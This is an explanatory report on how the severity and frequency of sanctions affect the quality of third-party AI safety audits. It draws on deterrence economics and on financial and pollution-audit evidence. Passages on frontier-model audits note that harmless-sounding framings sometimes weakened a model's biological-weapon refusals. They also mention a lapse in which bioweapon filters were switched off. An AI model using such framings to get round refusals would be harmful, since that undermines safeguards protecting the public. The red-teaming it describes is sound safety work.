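# Sanctions on AI auditors: how enforcement severity and frequency affect the quality of audits

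## AI auditors, licences and the range of sanctions

An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that checks an AI developer's systems, controls or safety claims and reports on them. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model's risks are below some level or that its safeguards work. Regulators and professional bodies can sanction auditors who do this work badly, with penalties ranging from a private warning to a ban from the profession. Nearly all the measured evidence about the effects of sanctions comes from financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and doctors, whom regulators have disciplined for decades.

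*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable models more narrowly, as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional meaning of "third-party". In a first-party audit a company audits its own products, in a second-party audit a customer checks its supplier, and in a third-party audit the auditor is an ostensibly independent body.

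In 2026, six large AI companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord contains no auditor qualifications or penalties, according to the National Law Review. Several US laws and bills go further by providing for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that a government has licensed or designated.

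### Checking a claim about biological weapons

In November 2026 the company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) concludes that Beam offers no "material bio uplift" to novices. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives to someone who wants to cause harm. An auditor of this claim would examine the tests behind it, the model's safeguards, and the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

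The most direct test was a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, and an expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

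Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. An auditor would also question the small sample and the lack of a group working without AI. One non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% (exact 95% confidence interval). Without unaided participants, nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 knew something beforehand or learned it from the model. The missing group matters little for the people who scored zero, since the model cannot have helped them much on this scale.

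In one automated biosecurity test, Beam worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps, and its average score was 27.9%. When Reflection counted the best of three attempts at each item, the score was 51.6%. A person with bad intentions can try more than once, so an auditor has to decide how many attempts to run and which score to use as the measure of risk.

Beam's safeguards consist largely of trained refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests on a benchmark, the second-best result among 13 models. The benchmark uses single questions, so it does not test whether Beam would keep refusing an attacker who rephrases and persists. An auditor would also want to know whether the refusals survive retraining, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

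SecureBio, the organisation that developed the refusal benchmark, checked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in this way. OpenAI gave it access to two unreleased versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the external biological content filters switched off. Besides running its standard tests, SecureBio had three experts spend about 22 hours talking with the models. They found that harmless-sounding framings could sometimes weaken a refusal, and that some refusals still contained part of the dangerous answer. They did not systematically test jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat safeguards, so they reported being uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

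Sound tests can still fail to support a developer's conclusion. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR decided that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, though the risk may still be very low. Outsiders can do a less thorough review using public documents. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon, but they criticised Anthropic for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts.

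### Why an auditor may do poor work

The developer usually chooses the auditor and often pays them. Raji and colleagues cite clear precedent in other fields for auditors being compromised when the company under audit selects, pays or employs them. Brundage and colleagues recommend contracts that make the fee independent of the result, but add that this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. AI auditors who take no money face the same pressure, since they need the developer's permission to examine the next model.

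SecureBio has published rules meant to limit this pressure. It asks for funding to cover its costs in some engagements and takes none in others, and it discloses which engagements are funded. It never accepts money that depends on its results. Developers see its reports before publication and may identify confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. These rules protect the content of a report, but developers can still choose not to invite SecureBio back.

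Effort also costs the auditor money, because under a fixed fee every extra expert hour or test run reduces its profit. Cheaper tests of dangerous capabilities tend to favour the client, since a model given less time and computing power looks less capable and therefore safer. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected a similar problem in one of Anthropic's own tests, where they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. An auditor who reran that test on the same budget would make the same error.

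A faulty audit may also never be discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed. Had the company stayed silent, an auditor who had certified those filters might never have been held accountable. Biological attacks are rare, so a wrong assurance about them can go years without any visible consequence. Even faults that affect many people can escape routine testing. Raji and colleagues report that the US government's regular tests of facial recognition software failed for many years to measure differences between demographic groups. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

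### Licence, registration and accreditation

The penalties available to a regulator depend on what an auditor needs to work. A licence is official permission to practise, and practising without one is unlawful. The authority that grants it normally checks the auditor's competence first and can attach conditions, such as a limit on how much of the auditor's income comes from one client.

Registration is entry on an official list. It can involve a demanding review or little more than a form and a fee, and its effect depends on the surrounding law. For example, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines auditors of companies listed in the United States. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit such a company, so removal from the register works like losing a licence.

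Accreditation is a standards or professional body's recognition that an auditor is competent. An auditor that loses it can keep working, except where a law or customer requires accreditation. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with tiers and endorsements in specialist areas such as biosecurity, and suggest that some buyers, such as governments, could require audit organisations to have it. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw credentials, fine auditors or refer them for enforcement.

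### Sanctions from lightest to heaviest

1. A private warning costs the auditor little beyond the time needed to answer it, because clients and competitors do not hear of it.
2. Required remediation means correcting the faults that the regulator found, for example by retraining staff or repeating tests. The auditor bears the cost of the work, and regulators often keep the faults private in return for prompt correction.
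3. A reprimand, or censure, is a formal finding of fault with no fine and no loss of licence. Its cost is to reputation, and so depends on whether the regulator publishes it and whether clients care.
4. A settlement with a fine ends the case by agreement. The auditor pays, often less than it might have after a hearing, and sometimes avoids admitting fault, which helps if injured investors or customers sue.
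5. A contested fine follows a hearing that the auditor has lost. On top of the fine come legal fees, months or years of distraction for senior staff, and a published finding that others can cite.
6. Suspension stops the auditor from practising for a set period. It loses the fees for that period, and clients who have to find a replacement may not return.
7. Revocation withdraws the licence or registration and closes that line of business, including for employees who had no part in the misconduct.
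8. A personal bar excludes a named individual from the work at any firm. It can end a career, and unlike a fine it is something an employer cannot pay on the individual's behalf.

The order is approximate, because a fine that a global accounting firm would barely notice could close a small non-profit evaluator, and a long suspension can destroy a firm as surely as revocation. Heavy sanctions can also make audits harder to get. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI, so revoking one organisation's licence could remove a noticeable part of the world's capacity. They also warn that auditors facing liability out of proportion to their fees may decline to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examination.

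### Severity, certainty and speed

Severity is the size of a sanction, certainty is the probability that poor work leads to one, and speed is how soon the sanction follows the poor work. Enforcement intensity combines severity with how often a regulator finds and sanctions wrongdoing.

A sanction is usually less certain than it looks, because several things must all happen first. Suppose that a regulator inspects one audit in ten, that inspectors notice half of the seriously deficient ones, and that the regulator sanctions 40% of the cases they notice. The probability that a deficient audit leads to a sanction is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 2%. At that rate a fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $20,000. An auditor who saves $50,000 by skipping tests still gains on average, unless the regulator raises the fine above $2.5 million or the probability of a sanction above 5%. Real auditors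 may not respond equally to those two changes. The speed of enforcement also matters, because after five years the responsible person may have retired, and newer models will have long since replaced an AI model.

A sanction can deter both the auditor who receives it (specific deterrence) and others who learn of it (general deterrence). A private warning can therefore produce specific deterrence but hardly any general deterrence. Revocations and bars also remove poor auditors from the market, which can raise average quality even if no remaining auditor works harder. Researchers who find better audits after a wave of bars have to separate the effect of removing poor auditors from the effect of deterrence.

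### Measuring audit quality

Audit quality is the probability that an auditor finds a material fault and reports it. It has two parts:

audit quality = P(auditor finds the fault) × P(auditor reports it, once found)

An auditor who finds 80% of faults but reports only half of those has a quality of 0.4. More effort raises the chance of finding faults, and independence from the client raises the chance of reporting them, so a sanction could improve one without changing the other.

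Outsiders can't observe either probability, so researchers have to use stand-ins. A clean report looks the same whether nothing was wrong or the auditor did not look. If ten of 100 safety claims are materially false, an auditor who catches nine of the ten will issue 91 clean reports, one of them wrong. An auditor who catches only three will issue 97 clean reports, seven of them wrong. Their clean reports are correct about 99% and 93% of the time, respectively, and a client who sees a handful of them could not tell the two auditors apart.

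In financial auditing, a common measure of audit quality is the number of restatements, which are companies' later corrections of their published accounts. A restatement suggests that the auditor missed an error. Restatements are public and easy to count, but they happen only when someone discovers the error and the company admits it, often years later. A low count can therefore reflect either good audits or poor detection. If auditors become more careful after a sanction and uncover old mistakes, restatements rise at first even though audits have improved.

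Inspection findings measure audit work more directly. An inspection is a regulator's routine review of a sample of an auditor's files, and researchers count the deficiencies that inspectors record. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the deficiency rate in their sample is a poor estimate of the rate across all audits. The rate can also change when inspectors' priorities change, even if the quality of auditors' work stays the same. A deficiency usually means that the auditor gathered too little evidence to support an opinion, but the accounts may still have been correct. Auditors who expect an inspection can also improve their paperwork more than their judgement.

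Repeated measurement tests a result directly by having someone else measure the same thing and compare. In auditing this is called re-performance. Brundage and colleagues suggest it for AI, using a second auditor with the same access as the first, along with checks on whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Re-performance is expensive, since it can mean paying for much of the audit twice. The AI system may also have changed between the two audits, and developers update systems often enough that an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks. Agreement between the auditors is weaker evidence if both used the same flawed test. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Before blaming the first auditor, a researcher must establish how much of the difference is due to chance.

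## What economic theory predicts about severity, frequency and audit quality

In economic models of enforcement, an auditor decides whether to work carelessly by weighing a guaranteed saving against the risk of a sanction. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) used this reasoning to analyse offences ranging from murder to tax evasion. Later economists adapted it to regulated companies and auditors. Most of their models assume that people know the odds of a sanction and care only about money.

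### The basic condition

In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than any other use of their time and money. Let s be the amount an auditor saves by working carelessly, p the probability that careless work leads to a sanction, and F everything the auditor loses when that happens. An auditor who cares only about average profit works carefully if

p × F ≥ s

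Heyes gives the same condition for companies deciding whether to obey environmental rules.

If careless work saves an auditor $0.4 million and has a 5% chance of leading to a sanction, the penalty must be at least $8 million ($0.4 million ÷ 0.05) to deter it.

For this auditor, only the product of p and F matters. A 5% chance of an $8 million penalty deters as much as a 50% chance of $0.8 million or a 0.5% chance of $80 million. Raising p costs the regulator more than raising F, because inspectors need salaries while fines are cheap to collect. Becker therefore found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines. He also noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are harsh. If a disciplinary panel convicts half as often after the penalty doubles, deterrence does not change.

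Whether severity or certainty deters more depends partly on the auditor's attitude to risk. An auditor who dislikes risk responds more to a 10% rise in the penalty than to a 10% rise in its probability, and an auditor who enjoys risk does the opposite. Becker pointed out that people with judicial experience usually think certainty deters more than severity, and that in his model this can be true only if offenders enjoy risk. Most auditors are unlikely to enjoy risk, but certainty can still matter more to them because many could not pay a very large penalty.

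Evidence from pollution control suggests that the basic condition is too simple. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, raising either the probability or the size of penalties could be counterproductive where enforcement was weak. Where it was already strong, both reduced pollution, and raising the probability was more effective.

Actual penalties can be far too low to meet this condition. *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA* (Stansbury, 2021) applies it to the main US law on minimum wages and overtime. For compliance to be more profitable than violation, a typical repeat violator would have to expect a chance of detection above 78%, or above 44% if it also expected to owe damages to its workers. For some companies in high-risk sectors, the chance of a government inspection in a given year may be as low as 2%.

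### Auditors with little to lose

If the auditor in the example has only $2 million, an $8 million fine deters no more than a $2 million one. To deter the auditor, the probability of a sanction must rise to $0.4 million ÷ $2 million, or 20%. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that when the harm from an offence exceeds the offender's wealth, the best available fine is the offender's entire wealth, and even that deters too little.

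If a regulator sanctions poor work before it causes harm, smaller fines can deter it, so auditors need less wealth to pay them. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. Deterring its use takes a $10 million fine if the owner pays only after a rupture, but a $1 million fine if the owner pays for using the tank at all. For an auditor, a rupture corresponds to a disaster that a proper audit would have prevented. If careless work leads to such a disaster 2% of the time, a regulator that waits for disasters needs a $20 million penalty, even if it traces every disaster to the responsible auditor. But a regulator that acts early has to judge how dangerous the poor work was, whereas after a disaster it can measure the damage.

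Auditors also have some control over how much they can lose. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) models auditors who may form companies to limit their liability. In the model, the wealthiest auditors incorporate and then take money out of the company so that anyone who sues it cannot claim that money. Regulators can respond by requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance, although an insured auditor has less reason to take care unless the insurer monitors its work.

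The prospect of losing future business can deter an auditor even if it has little present wealth. If losing the licence also destroys $3 million of future profit, the auditor's total loss is $5 million, and an 8% probability is enough. Revocation only costs an auditor the profit it cannot earn elsewhere, so the threat is weaker for a large consulting firm that could move its audit staff to equally profitable projects.

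Lost business may matter more than fines in practice. Dharmasiri, Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Consequences of Ethical and Audit Violations*, studied 298 disciplinary orders that the PCAOB settled between 2005 and 2020. When an order fined a firm, the fine averaged $152,876. A fine of that size could not cancel out a $0.4 million saving even if every careless auditor had to pay it. Lawsuits can add to the loss in the United States, but Rothenberg notes that auditors face virtually no legal liability in some other countries.

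Future profit also gives auditors a reason to please their clients. Suppose that $1 million of the $3 million comes from one developer, who will leave after an unfavourable report. Hiding a fault now saves the auditor $1 million, so even with the full $5 million at stake, the probability of a sanction must be at least 20% for hiding it to be unprofitable. Penalties set to stop auditors from skipping tests may therefore fail to stop them from hiding faults.

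A penalty on the firm may not affect the person who did the work. The firm can cut an employee's pay or dismiss the employee, but Polinsky and Shavell argue that this may be too weak a threat when the employee has few assets, and they suggest personal criminal liability for such cases. Barring the employee from audit work operates similarly, since the employee loses future earnings that the firm could not have taken.

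Settlements also reduce the expected loss. Suppose an accused auditor has an 80% chance of losing a hearing and paying $2 million, and each side would spend $0.2 million on lawyers. The auditor expects a hearing to cost $1.8 million and the regulator expects to gain $1.4 million, so both would prefer any settlement between those amounts to a hearing. Polinsky and Shavell reason that settlements must weaken deterrence, because offenders would not agree to them otherwise. A regulator can compensate by raising the penalties auditors would face at a hearing, but this fails once the penalty equals everything the auditor owns.

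### Wrongful sanctions

Regulators sometimes punish auditors who did nothing wrong. If this happens to 4% of careful auditors, careful work no longer guarantees safety. Only the difference between the two probabilities gives an auditor a reason to take care:

(probability of a sanction if careless − probability if careful) × F ≥ s

If $5 million is at stake, the difference must be 8 percentage points, so the probability for careless auditors must rise from 8% to 12%.

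Polinsky and Shavell separate the chance of an investigation from the chance of a mistake during one. Suppose the regulator examines 40% of audits and wrongly sanctions 10% of the careful ones it examines, which gives the 4% chance that a careful audit is sanctioned. To reach the 12% chance needed to deter careless work, it must sanction 30% of the careless audits it examines. It can therefore fail to sanction the other 70% and still deter careless work, but only because it examines so many audits.

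A careful auditor with a 4% chance of a wrongful $5 million penalty expects to lose $0.2 million. Doubling the penalty to $10 million would let the regulator deter carelessness by catching 8% of careless auditors instead of 12%, but it would also double the careful auditor's expected loss to $0.4 million. Keeping the penalty at $5 million and reducing wrongful sanctions from 4% to 1% would help both the regulator and the careful auditor. The share of careless auditors the regulator must catch would fall from 12% to 9%, and the careful auditor's expected loss would fall to $50,000. Spending on competent investigators and appeals can therefore strengthen deterrence, although a stricter standard of proof lets more careless auditors escape sanctions.

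### Vague standards

An AI auditor may not know how much testing a regulator will later consider sufficient. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee observe that economists often assume people know in advance what a rule requires, which is rarely true in practice. They show that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. When the standard is unclear, extra work lowers the risk of a sanction, which encourages excessive care. But if the regulator's judgement is unpredictable enough, careful auditors are sometimes sanctioned and careless ones sometimes escape, so taking care is no longer worth the effort.

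A numerical example shows both effects. Suppose that a proper audit takes 1,000 hours at $400 an hour, or $400,000. The regulator inspects 20% of audits, and an auditor whose work it judges inadequate loses $5 million. If the regulator measures the work perfectly, the auditor does exactly 1,000 hours. If the regulator's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 100 hours, the auditor's cheapest choice on average is to work about 1,210 hours. With a standard deviation of 500 hours, it is to work about 1,590 hours, or 59% more than a proper audit requires.

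At a standard deviation of 1,000 hours, the auditor does best by doing no work. An auditor who does nothing has a 17% chance of a sanction, compared with 10% for one who works the full 1,000 hours. This difference of 7 percentage points is less than the 8 that the deterrence condition requires. A regulator that sees auditors overworking may conclude that its vague standard is working well, but auditors may stop working altogether if the standard becomes vaguer.

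*Probabilistic Compliance* supports clearer rules for a different reason. In its model, people tend to take more compliant positions when there is less legal uncertainty. But clear rules have their own weakness in auditing, because an auditor can satisfy a checklist without thinking about dangers it omits.

### Heavier scrutiny after a bad record

Companies often obey regulations even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation, which Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarise. The regulator divides companies into two groups, rarely inspecting the cooperative ones and enforcing the rules much more heavily against the others. A violation can move a company into the second group, so companies fear the years of scrutiny that follow as well as the fine.

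Suppose the auditor saving $0.4 million faces a 10% chance of a $2 million fine. The expected fine is only $0.2 million, too low to outweigh the saving. If a bad record also brings extra inspections and lost work that cost another $2 million over the following years, the expected loss rises to $0.4 million, which is enough to make careful work worthwhile. The regulator spends most of its inspection budget on auditors who have already failed.

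Later work found limits to this result. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that it may not hold when companies' compliance costs differ and the regulator does not know them. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two inspection groups according to their records. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and a simple model in which people calculate imperfectly explained the gap.

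Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, plan to measure how much of this applies to financial auditors. They distinguish static deterrence, which is an auditor's response to the current inspection, from dynamic deterrence, which is the wish to avoid a record that brings tougher inspections later. In their model, the chance that the PCAOB reports a deficiency is the chance that the audit is deficient multiplied by the intensity of monitoring, which depends on whether the last inspection was clean.

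The paper is a proposal with no estimates yet, but it includes a two-period simulation with illustrative numbers. In the simulation, high effort cuts the chance of a deficient audit from 60% to 20%. One regulator detects and reports 27% of deficiencies regardless of the auditor's record, while another reports 23% after a clean inspection and 90% after a bad one. The second regulator uses about 3% less monitoring in total, and its auditors exert about 1% more effort and have about 4% fewer reported deficiencies.

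Most of the effort in this simulation comes from static deterrence. Under the model's formula, an auditor with a clean record who ignored the future would choose high effort 42.2% of the time, and concern about the next period raises this only to 43.3%. Dynamic deterrence would be stronger if auditors gave more weight to the future, if the gap between the two levels of scrutiny were wider, or if effort did more to prevent deficiencies. It would be weak for an auditor who plans to leave the business or can start again under a new name. Unreliable testing methods would also weaken it, because careful auditors would get bad records too.

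### How stronger enforcement can reduce audit effort

A government can also check the audited companies directly, which can change how hard their auditors work. Ewert and Wagenhofer's *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality* (2019) finds that these checks and auditing reinforce each other when enforcement is weak, but that one can replace the other when enforcement is strong. An earlier version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), explains the mechanism in detail.

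In that version, a manager receives a bonus for reporting high earnings and may inflate a poor result. The auditor then decides how hard to look for the truth. Afterwards a public enforcer reviews the published accounts, and the auditor pays a price if the enforcer exposes an inflated figure that the audit missed. The auditor's best level of effort after receiving a favourable report is

effort = (probability that the report hides a poor result) × (probability that the enforcer uncovers it) × (auditor's loss ÷ cost of effort)

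Effort here is the probability that the auditor discovers the true result. A better enforcer uncovers a larger share of inflated results, which raises the second factor and encourages the auditor to work. But it also deters managers from inflating reports, which lowers the first factor, the share of favourable reports that are inflated. Suppose the third factor is 1. If 30% of favourable reports are inflated and the enforcer uncovers 50% of inflated results, effort is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the enforcer uncovers 90% and, in response, only 10% of favourable reports are inflated, effort falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

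Ewert and Wagenhofer prove that an auditor's effort rises with the enforcer's effectiveness up to some point above 50%, then declines. With a perfect enforcer, managers stop inflating their results and the auditor stops working. This can make the accounts worse overall, because auditors also find unintentional errors that the enforcer does not look for. An AI developer's safety claim can likewise be wrong because its tests were too weak, even if nobody meant to mislead.

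Second, stricter enforcement can make accounts worse because it prevents manipulation that corrects errors as well as manipulation that introduces them. Accounting systems sometimes report a low result by mistake when the true result is high, and a manager who inflates such a report accidentally makes it more accurate. This seems less relevant to AI safety, where a developer that exaggerates will rarely make its claim more accurate.

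In the 2016 model, by contrast, raising the auditor's own loss always increases audit effort. The model therefore gives no reason to expect sanctions on auditors to make them lazier, but it does give some reason to think that a very effective government office reviewing developers' safety claims could.

### Persuasion first, then escalation

In their 1992 theory of responsive regulation, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of enforcement, which Dharmasiri and colleagues apply to auditors. The regulator starts at the bottom with advice and training. If those fail, it moves up to warnings, then administrative sanctions, and finally suspension or revocation. Most cases should end near the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend trying persuasion first because harsh punishment for minor faults can provoke resistance from people who would otherwise have obeyed.

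Economic models support much of this when the regulator and the auditor expect to meet again. Escalation after repeated failures resembles Harrington's two groups. Scholz used evolutionary game theory in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* to work out when cooperation between regulators and companies benefits society. The regulator must punish cheating but forgive companies that return to compliance. The companies must care enough about future encounters to give up short-term gains, and suitable sanctions must be available, so persuasion without a credible threat is not enough.

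Economists also have their own argument for reserving the heaviest penalties for the worst conduct. If skipping a test and inventing its result both lead to revocation, an auditor who has skipped the test faces no heavier penalty for inventing a result. Polinsky and Shavell call the incentive to choose the less harmful offence "marginal deterrence", and it requires penalties that rise with harm.

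The two approaches conflict over the first offence. Suppose that a careless audit has a 20% chance of detection and that the first detection always leads to a warning. On average the auditor will complete five careless audits before the warning arrives, saving $2 million. An auditor who only wants money can stop when warned and keep the savings. To meet the economic condition, the regulator must impose a real penalty on first detection, or heavy scrutiny afterwards that costs the auditor as much. The conflict is sharpest when a single bad audit could contribute to irreversible harm, since the regulator may not get a chance to escalate.

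Becker's cheapest policy combines rare inspections with huge fines, while a regulator who relies on persuasion needs regular contact to learn which auditors are cooperating. The two approaches differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about why people break rules. Training will help more than a fine if an auditor missed a fault because nobody had taught it a new testing method, but a fine works better if the auditor knew the method and skipped it to save money. A regulator usually cannot tell which happened from one deficient file, but ignorance is a less plausible explanation for a second failure after training.

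### Costs of harsh sanctions

Heavy penalties encourage auditors to concentrate on what inspectors can see. Polinsky and Shavell describe a factory whose owner must install a pollution filter. Inspectors can easily confirm that the filter is there, but not that anyone cleans it, so the owner has too little reason to clean it. In auditing, inspectors can count documents and hours more easily than they can assess the rigour of a test. An auditor facing a ruinous penalty may therefore protect itself by documenting routine checks, and spend less time looking for unexpected dangers.

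Auditors may also refuse to approve claims that are probably true. Suppose an auditor believes a safety claim is 97% likely to be correct, and wrongly approving it would carry a 50% chance of costing the auditor $5 million. Approval has an expected cost of 0.03 × 0.50 × $5 million, or $75,000. If refusing would lose only $50,000 of business, the auditor refuses. Regulators who punish missed faults but never false alarms encourage this caution, and developers then have to delay or restrict models that are safe.

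Auditors pass some of the cost of sanctions on to clients through higher fees. Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, showed that audit fees reflect both the information an audit provides and the chance to claim money from the auditor if the work is substandard. Higher fees can also pay for better work. Guo, in *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement*, found that auditors involved in exam-cheating scandals charged more after enforcement, an increase Guo attributed to greater effort. But when a client pays an extra $0.2 million to cover a careful auditor's expected loss from wrongful sanctions, it gets no additional testing in return.

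If clients will not pay higher fees to cover the risk of sanctions, good auditors may leave. Suppose a careful auditor earns $0.3 million before sanctions. With a 4% chance of wrongly losing $5 million, it still expects to make $0.1 million. If the penalty doubles to $10 million, it expects to lose $0.1 million and does better to quit. A careless competitor earns $0.7 million before sanctions because it saves $0.4 million by skipping tests. It has only $2 million to lose, so even with a 12% chance of a sanction it expects to make $0.46 million and stays in the market.

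Other models and the available evidence suggest different patterns of exit. In Dye's 1995 model, the least wealthy auditors leave or earn less once the wealthiest can protect their money. Liu and Matsuno cite research finding that PCAOB inspections led lower-quality auditors to leave the market, which is what a regulator would want. The size of the penalty may affect who survives. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, Watson (2025) found that high fines after surprise safety inspections of US workplaces reduced employment and made closures more likely, while low fines had the opposite effects.

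## Experiments that changed how auditors were checked and paid

In 2009 the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and four economists began a two-year randomised trial of a new way to hire, pay and check auditors. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements so the economists could compare reported pollution with real pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

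### Gujarat's audit system before the trial

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit scheme in 1996 because ordinary inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a yearly report to the factory and the regulator.

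Auditors who invented readings ran little risk despite strict rules, because the regulator considered audit reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. An audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, and it could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor that filed an inaccurate report and void its reports on other factories. In the deterrence condition, F was large but p was close to zero.

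Factories paid about INR 24,000 (roughly $480) on average for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about INR 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. Auditors and people at the factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as INR 10,000. Firms known for leniency attracted clients, and firms that skipped the sampling could undercut their competitors.

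### The four changes

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

1. The economists picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat INR 45,000, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
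3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges never audited factories of this class, so they had no clients among them to protect.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received INR 52,500 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the least accurate quarter INR 35,000, which kept the average at INR 45,000.

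To score accuracy, the economists subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by that pollutant's standard deviation. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a positive score meant they were too high.

If each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated as a check, an auditor with several clients is unlikely to go unchecked for long. Assuming the chances are independent, an auditor who visits five factories three times each has only a 3.5% chance (0.8 to the power of 15) of avoiding every check.

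### Fewer false reports of compliance

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of factories fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors had written down a plausible number without measuring anything.

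Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch does not prove dishonesty. However, honest errors would not cluster just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, the results near the end of the second year were approximately as follows:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
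| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The difference fell by 81%, but some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system. The result therefore cannot be due to more honest firms joining the new system, or to the extra income, which a firm had whichever factory it was visiting. When Duflo and colleagues instead compared each firm's readings directly with the repeat measurements, the estimated effect was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12).

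### What checking alone contributed

The trial cannot isolate the effect of repeat measurements, because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Without checks, a factory could have bribed the auditor to ignore the new rules. If the fee had not covered the cost of sampling, honest auditors would have lost money.

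Some less rigorous evidence separates the effects of the new system's parts. Auditors reported higher pollution under the new system from the first season, a year before the bonus began, so they did not need an explicit reward for accuracy to change their behaviour. When the bonus started, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The economists did not randomise the bonus, so attributing this rise to it assumes that no other change at that moment affected only one group.

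The control group provides evidence about the effect of checking alone. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise repeat measurements at control factories too. Audit firms then reported more accurately at control factories if one of their clients had recently been checked. Those factories still chose and paid their auditors, so the auditors probably became more accurate because they now thought a check was more likely. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. It matters for AI auditing because it suggests that checks can improve reports even when clients choose and pay their auditors.

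The bonus was probably too small to make honest work profitable by itself. Travelling to a factory, taking samples and analysing them in a laboratory cost about INR 26,000. An auditor who invented the readings would have saved that amount and lost at most INR 17,500 by falling from the top pay band to the bottom one. Under the stated rules, the auditor would have lost nothing in the first year. Many auditors worked honestly anyway, perhaps because they expected the regulator to exclude or decertify those with poor results.

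The trial's only penalty was the lowest pay band, and it imposed no fines, suspensions or bans. It shows that auditors respond to better checks and incentives, but it does not measure the effect of harsher discipline.

### The effect on pollution

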